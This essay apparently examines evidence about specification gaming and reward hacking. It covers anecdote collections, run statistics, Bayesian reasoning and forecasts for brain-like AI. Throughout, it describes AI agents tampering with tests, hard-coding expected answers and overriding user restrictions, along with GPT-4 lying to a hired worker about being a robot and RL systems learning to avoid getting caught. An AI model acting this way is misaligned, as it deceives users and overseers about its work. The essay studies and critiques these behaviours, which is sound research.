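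The largest collection is the website *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild. It holds 3,607 user complaints about AI agents, taken from the programming site GitHub and the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. Nobody has verified the reports. A language model sorted them into categories and labelled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking. The site makers' post of the same title nevertheless calls the collection "over three thousand examples of reward hacking", using the term for a wider family of behaviour that includes overriding a user's restrictions to finish a task. Adding the complaints labelled as spoofed metrics or test tampering would raise the count from 217 to at most 349.

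The 6.0% is a share of complaints, not of all agent sessions. Few people post about an agent that did what they asked. The figure would be the same whether the 217 reports came from a million sessions or a hundred million.

### The same cases in several lists

The collections overlap too much to count as independent evidence. Krakovna drew on the examples that Lehman and colleagues had gathered, then joined Lehman and Clune in writing the 2026 collection, which its authors describe as a sequel to the 2018 one. The evolved radio appears in Krakovna's list, in the 2026 collection, and in the paper where Skalse and colleagues introduced their definition of hacking, but all three refer to the same set of experiments.

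Newer lists draw on one another in the same way. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, collected for its Frontier Risk Report of early 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites that report, along with Anthropic's accounts of its own incidents and several papers.

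Details can also change as a story passes from one list to another. In Lehman and colleagues' version, only one evolved program deleted its test's target files. In the entry that Boing Boing quoted, GenProg "learns to delete the target output files", which makes a single lucky edit sound like a strategy that selection built up.

A better-known story changed more when it was checked. In 2023, news reports said that GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied about being a robot. Dharna and colleagues went back to the technical report on the test and found that the researchers running it had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and relayed the messages. The model did choose the lie, claiming to have a vision impairment. Checking stories against their sources is one of the most useful things a collection can do.

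### The controller that stopped monsters from firing

Even an accurate account can mislead a reader sorting cases by optimizer. Readers can easily mistake Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller for a product of RL, because the two write about an agent that maximizes its cumulative reward, and most of the neighbouring anecdotes in the 2026 collection involve RL.

Ha and Schmidhuber's system had three parts. One neural network learned to compress each frame of Doom into a short code, and a second learned to predict what would happen next. Together they formed a playable imitation of the game. Their training rewarded accurate reconstruction and prediction, not winning. The third part, a very small controller, played inside the imitation. Only this controller was trained on the game's score, using an evolution strategy called CMA-ES.

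The controller could read the internal state of the predicting network, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made a fireball disappear as it began to form.

An evolutionary search found the exploit, but the flaw came from a network trained by prediction. Labelling the case "RL" would therefore misdescribe the search method, while "evolution" alone would omit the network's role.

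Dharna and colleagues list 12 anecdotes under reward hacking. Seven involve RL, two involve evolution (the Doom controller and the evolved radio), and one, the humanoid that glided on its hips, involves both. The other two are an image-translation system and GPT-4's CAPTCHA test. With so few cases, one misclassification matters. Moving the Doom controller to RL would leave the evolved radio as the only purely evolutionary case.

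### The chance of at least one example

Suppose that an optimizer games its score with probability p in each run, that the runs are independent, and that researchers carry out N of them. The chance that no run contains gaming is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table compares an optimizer that games its score once in a thousand runs with one that does so once in ten.

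| Runs | p = 0.001 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | More than 99.999% |

An example found within ten runs would be strong evidence that the optimizer has the higher rate. After 10,000 runs, both optimizers are almost certain to have produced one, so a list that shows only that an example exists can't distinguish them, even though their rates differ by a factor of 100. For a whole field, 10,000 runs is not many, since Vaid's experiments alone had twice as many sessions.

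A complete list of examples would distinguish the two optimizers, because on average the first would game its score in 10 of the 10,000 runs and the second in 1,000. But a case is listed only if someone notices it, thinks it worth reporting and submits it, and an editor then selects it. If people reported all 10 cases from the first optimizer and one in a hundred from the second, each would have 10 entries. Editors also leave out repeats, so a thousand agents circling the same lagoon would probably appear as one anecdote.

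Runs are often not independent either, because a flaw in an environment affects every run in it. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 runs in each of 100 environments, and that either all the runs in an environment game the score or none do. There are then effectively only 100 trials. If each environment has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that its runs exploit, the chance of seeing any example is 9.5%, compared with 99.995% for 10,000 independent runs. A researcher therefore needs to know the number of environments as well as the number of runs.

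Lehman and colleagues conclude that the diversity and abundance of their examples suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution. It may well be, and experienced researchers are in a good position to know. But 90 submissions from a field with decades of experiments are also compatible with a low rate per run. The paper proposes a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised, which would be better evidence. Its wording would matter, because asking whether someone had ever seen an exploit would run into the same problem. A researcher who has done many runs over a career could easily have seen one even if the rate per run is low.

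### What anecdotes are good for

None of this matters if the question is whether something can happen, because one sound case is enough. Casey Chu and colleagues used CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert images from one kind to another and back, to turn aerial photographs into maps and then recover the photographs. A map has far less detail than a photograph, so an accurate recovery should have been impossible. Yet a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, even though that part of the map looked plain grey. The system had hidden the detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. CycleGAN uses neither evolution nor RL, so this case alone shows that other methods can also produce such behaviour.

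A single case can also reveal a mechanism. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would use a cable to brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Anyone who understands this can look for the same fault in another simulator without knowing how often evolution finds it. Feldt's experience also led to ideas about using evolution to test software, which helped start a research field.

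Anecdotes preserve results that papers tend to omit. Lehman and colleagues explain that authors usually report only their final, successful experiments, and that reviewers often punish those who do otherwise. Published results can therefore make gaming look rarer than it is. If a team sees exploits in 5 runs, repairs the score and then completes 20 runs without exploits, its paper may report only the 20. The apparent rate is then zero, although the team saw gaming in 5 of 25 runs. Collections of anecdotes make the opposite error by keeping the 5 and dropping the 20, and averaging the two kinds of source would not correct either error.

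Krakovna also argues that a long list is useful because people who hear one example often reply that the designer could simply close that loophole, which is harder to say after reading fifty. This is a fair use of the list, because fifty different loopholes are good evidence that designers fail to foresee many kinds of flaw, even if each one appeared only once in a very large number of runs.

### What a usable record would contain

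Researchers have rates of specification gaming for coding agents and evolved program repairs because they began with a fixed set of tasks and counted every outcome. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, did this with 154 hard programming problems, in an environment where agents could easily cheat by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into their code. They looked for cheating using tests the agents had not seen, language models as judges, and checks for changes to the test files, and compared all three methods with human review.

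*EvilGenie* also marks nine ambiguous problems separately, so readers can leave them out of the count. In some, the grader accepts only one of several valid answers, and in others, a test contradicts the problem's description. An honest solution can fail on these problems, which makes it harder to judge an agent that writes special code for the test. The paper's rates of cheating apply to agents with an easy opportunity to cheat, not to programming in general.

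Researchers would need a more detailed record to compare optimizers. Before the first run, they would have to write down what the score was meant to measure, because people disagree afterwards about whether a robot walking on its elbows is an exploit. They would list the optimizer for each part of the system, which would have settled the question about the Doom controller. They would also record the number of environments, the number of runs and the amount of search in each run. After a repair, they would keep the earlier runs in the record and note what changed. Each case would have a link to the original experiment, so that nobody counted a retelling as a second case.

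The record would need an error rate for the method used to detect gaming. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs contain gaming, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of honest runs. It will flag 80 real cases and 198 false ones, so a true rate of 1% will look like 2.8%. When gaming is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, so someone has to check samples of both the runs it flags and the runs it passes.

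Runs without gaming should be recorded even when there is nothing else to report, though a collection of anecdotes would leave them out. If an optimizer gamed its score in 1% of runs, 300 independent runs would have only a 5% chance of containing no exploit. Three hundred runs without an exploit are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate in that environment is below 1%.

Collecting some of this information would take little work. Dharna and colleagues keep a public repository for new anecdotes, and they could ask each contributor how many runs the team carried out, how many of those anyone inspected, and how many contained the exploit. Many contributors would have to guess for old experiments, but those with recent experiments could often check their logs.

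## What recurrence implies for AI systems built differently

Forecasts about AI built on principles other than today's deep learning have to rest on the record of other optimizers, because nobody can measure how often a system games its score before the system exists. That record supports some forecasts much better than others. The most modest forecast is that such a system could game its score. Predicting that it would do so often is a bigger step. Whether it would cheat despite knowing what the user wants, as some coding agents now do, is a separate question.

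### Whether a new system could game its score

AI systems built differently could almost certainly game their specifications too, and this conclusion hardly depends on the eight cases. Skalse and colleagues proved, without assuming anything about how the optimizer works, that nearly every practical score is hackable, so their result also covers algorithms that haven't been invented yet. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers can't tell in advance when more optimization will become harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimization.

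But optimizing an incomplete score is not always harmful. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the score omits some features that people value. Resources are limited, so maximizing the score pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

In one of Neth's examples, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, and can have any combination for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The score measures only happiness. Maximizing it gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If people started with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they started with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth also describes a case where maximizing the incomplete score also maximizes the true value. Whether a flawed score does damage therefore depends on what it omits, how low the omitted features can go and how good things were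 at the start.

### How much one more case should change a forecast

Suppose someone considers the general view and the separate-mechanisms view equally likely, and then tests another optimizer on a score with a known flaw. Suppose also, for illustration, that the probability of the optimizer gaming the score is 0.95 if the general view is right and 0.6 if the separate-mechanisms view is right. If the optimizer games the score, Bayes' rule gives the general view a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6), or 61%.

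The table shows how other evidence would change the same starting point of 50%.

| Evidence | Its probability on the general view | Its probability on the separate-mechanisms view | Resulting probability of the general view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, with gaming | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% |
| Five independent tests, all with gaming | 0.77 | 0.08 | 91% |
| Five related tests, all with gaming | 0.91 | 0.43 | 68% |
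| A report that at least one of five independent tests had gaming | Over 0.999 | 0.99 | 50.3% |
| One test, without gaming | 0.05 | 0.40 | 11% |

In the row for related tests, each of the last four tests has an 80% chance of simply repeating the first result, perhaps because the same flaw caused both, so the five tests together provide little more evidence than one.

A reader who has only a list of examples has almost no evidence for either view, because at least one exploit is nearly certain under both. If the researchers had published all five results and the optimizer had gamed the score in only three, the probability of the general view would have fallen to 6%. Even a single test without gaming would lower it to 11%, a much larger change than a single exploit produces, so the tests that lists leave out can be the most informative.

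Observing one exploit changes the forecast less than it changes the probability of the theory. Before any test, the chance that the optimizer would game the score was 77.5%, the average of 95% and 60%. After one exploit, the chance that the next optimizer will game a similar score is 81%. On these numbers, gaming is more likely than not under both views, so a designer who doubts there is a single mechanism should still check for exploits.

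### When several cases count as separate evidence

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several methods that are at least partly independent all reach it. If five methods each have a 20% chance of misleading us and their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead us is 0.03%. If the errors all have the same source, the chance is still 20%. Wimsatt warns that people often assume independence without checking it, which creates an illusion of robustness.

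The example comes from biology. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models, built by biologists with different opinions, had predicted that natural selection between groups would rarely matter. Michael Wade then found a strong effect in experiments with flour beetles. When Wade went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions among them, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made them all. Wimsatt attributes the agreement to habits of simplification that the biologists shared.

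Many reported cases of specification gaming come from overlapping lists, and the coding agents among them all learned from human writing and had broadly similar training. Ten such agents cheating is therefore weaker evidence about what optimization does than ten independent tests would be.

However, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) showed that positive results from one doubtful instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis more than positive results from several independent ones. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise gives random answers, of which 20% are positive. Starting from even odds, two positive answers from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 79%, while one positive answer from each of two instruments raises it to 71%. A random instrument would rarely give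 two positive answers in a row, so the repetition suggests that the instrument works.

*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) questioned the assumption that unreliable sources are random, since they may be biased in one direction. If the faulty instrument is stuck on one answer, with a 20% chance that the answer is positive, a second reading from it adds nothing. Two positive readings then give a probability of 61% if they come from one instrument, but still give 71% if they come from two. A list that accepts only clear hacks is like the stuck instrument, because its entries would all be hacks however rare hacking was.

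Later work has not established a simple rule relating the variety of evidence to the strength of its support. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* found that more varied evidence can provide weaker support even when the sources are probably reliable, and called the thesis at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes (2020) showed in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that some of Claveau's exceptions disappear with a better measure of partial independence.

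### Designers as the common cause

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks that independence is the wrong test. New evidence is useful if it can rule out a specific rival explanation, even if it closely resembles the earlier evidence. The botanist Robert Brown's experiments in 1827 were far from independent, but each ruled out a rival. After seeing pollen grains from one plant move about in water, he tried pollen from other plants. It moved too, so the unusual shape of the first grains was not the cause. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved, which ruled out a life force.

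Specification gaming may instead recur because of how people design the scores. In all eight cases, people chose a fairly simple score and left some of their requirements unstated. Sims's score did not require the creatures to stay upright, and Layzell's did not require the circuit to generate its own signal. Testing another optimizer can't rule out this explanation if people write the new score in the same way.

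People have good reasons to write such scores. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics*, points out that their time and resources are limited and that long-term results are not available when they need a measure. Journal editors would like to know whether other researchers can replicate a study, but they have to decide whether to publish it before anyone has tried.

Cases without a human designer would be the best evidence against this rival explanation. John and colleagues offer several from brains and animal behaviour, but there a researcher has to decide what the goal was. Learned reward models provide a partial test. Nobody wrote their scores as a simple formula, yet both best-of-n sampling and RL overoptimized them. This suggests that gaming does not require a crude handwritten rule. But people, or a model standing in for them, still supplied the limited set of judgements the reward models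 learned from.

A more direct test would keep the optimizer the same and vary the time and help people have to design the score. One team could have an afternoon, and another a month and help from people paid to find loopholes. If the second team's score led to much less gaming, the designers' limitations would be an important cause.

The designer explanation is compatible with the general view, since it explains why scores are imperfect, but it shows more clearly what would have to change. The problem would persist under a new paradigm if people still had to specify what they want in advance, in a form that a machine can calculate. It would not arise where the score and the intent coincide, as in Go. It might shrink if a system could infer unstated requirements and was inclined to respect them, or if people gave rewards only after checking the real results.

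David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed something close to that last option for AI that learns mainly from its own experience. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the system would use their feedback to adjust its reward function. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the proposal will not work. One of his general objections is that a reward based on observed behaviour can't distinguish avoiding bad actions from avoiding getting caught. Feedback would help with the failures that users notice, but it could also reward a system for hiding the others.

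### How often it would happen

Knowing only a new system's paradigm would tell us little about how often it would game its score. Current language models all combine pretraining with further training, but their cheating rates in Gray Swan's scenarios range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Gui attributes agents' searches for hidden answers to leaky training environments, not to intelligence. The environment in which a model is used also matters. Thaman cut cheating by almost 90% by changing that environment, without retraining any model.

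Despite this variation, the paradigm might still affect rates of specification gaming, with a new kind of system having higher or lower rates across the board. But a comparison would need several systems of each kind, tested on the same tasks, because one model with an unusually high or low rate could easily skew the result.

Some people expect gaming to decline before AI systems become extremely capable. In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader argues that gaming holds back capabilities too. An AI system rewarded for writing research papers that look good may produce ones that don't work. Systems such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, became superhuman in settings where there was almost nothing to hack. On this argument, developers would have to solve much of the problem before RL could produce similar results in science or software.

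Byrnes replies that developers need only withhold the reward until they are sure that the paper or program works. An AI that can learn from such infrequent rewards could become very capable and profitable even if no one has solved the wider problem. Byrnes also expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of models like o3 soon, without new ideas. Gray Swan's rates vary widely, which suggests that the correction is at least not automatic.

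Both sides agree that developers have a strong incentive to fix failures that make a product worse. This is a reason to expect visible gaming to be rarer in any commercially successful system. The incentive doesn't extend to exploits that nobody detects, because those don't reduce sales.

### Brain-like AI and the form that gaming might take

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes makes the most detailed case that gaming will return in a different kind of AI, a "brain-like" system that nobody has built. Such a system would learn a model of the world, use it to plan, and learn from rewards which plans to prefer. It would keep learning while in use and would not acquire its behaviour by imitating human text.

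Byrnes thinks that imitation is the main reason today's language models usually behave well. In his made-up example, a model's chance of writing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all its RL. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in that improvement, or 95%. Because the model learns to do what people do, it picks up human habits and common sense along with the skill.

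A brain-like AI would learn about people without becoming like them. It could learn exactly what its users want and remain indifferent to it. Similarly, someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already want ice cream. The AI's own preferences would come from a reward function that programmers wrote, so Byrnes expects it to follow the code rather than what the programmers meant.

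Byrnes anticipates an objection from people who work on language models, that when RL pushes a model too hard against a learned reward, the model often just produces harmless nonsense. Byrnes answers that this reflects the weakness of current RL, and that a better algorithm would pursue the wrong goal competently. Even with today's algorithms, gaming does not always make a system incompetent. GRPO sometimes trained a model to write meaningless symbols, but CUDA-L1 wrote working kernels that exploited a timer.

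This argument depends on where a system's abilities come from, not on its architecture. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes writes that the same reasoning would apply to future language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from RL. The finding that language models gamed more after RL training in reasoning gives this some support, but it is weak evidence about a system with no pretraining.

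Byrnes does not regard the outcome as inevitable either. Humans also learn from rewards, and most care about other people to some extent. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a suitable reward function exists, but says nobody yet knows how to write one.

If Byrnes is right, a brain-like AI could know what its user wanted and cheat anyway, as some coding agents do. But unlike a coding agent with fixed weights, a system that kept learning could be rewarded for cheating on a user's task, and each success could strengthen the habit. Simpler systems built on new principles might have no concept of a user, and their exploits would then be more like those of Sims's creatures or Layzell's circuits.

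Remedies that work on language models might not work on AI systems built differently. Anthropic's researchers think that telling a model it was allowed to cheat limited its other misbehaviour because human writing links forbidden cheating with bad character. A system that had never learned to imitate human writing might not make this association, and permission to cheat would then not limit its other misbehaviour.
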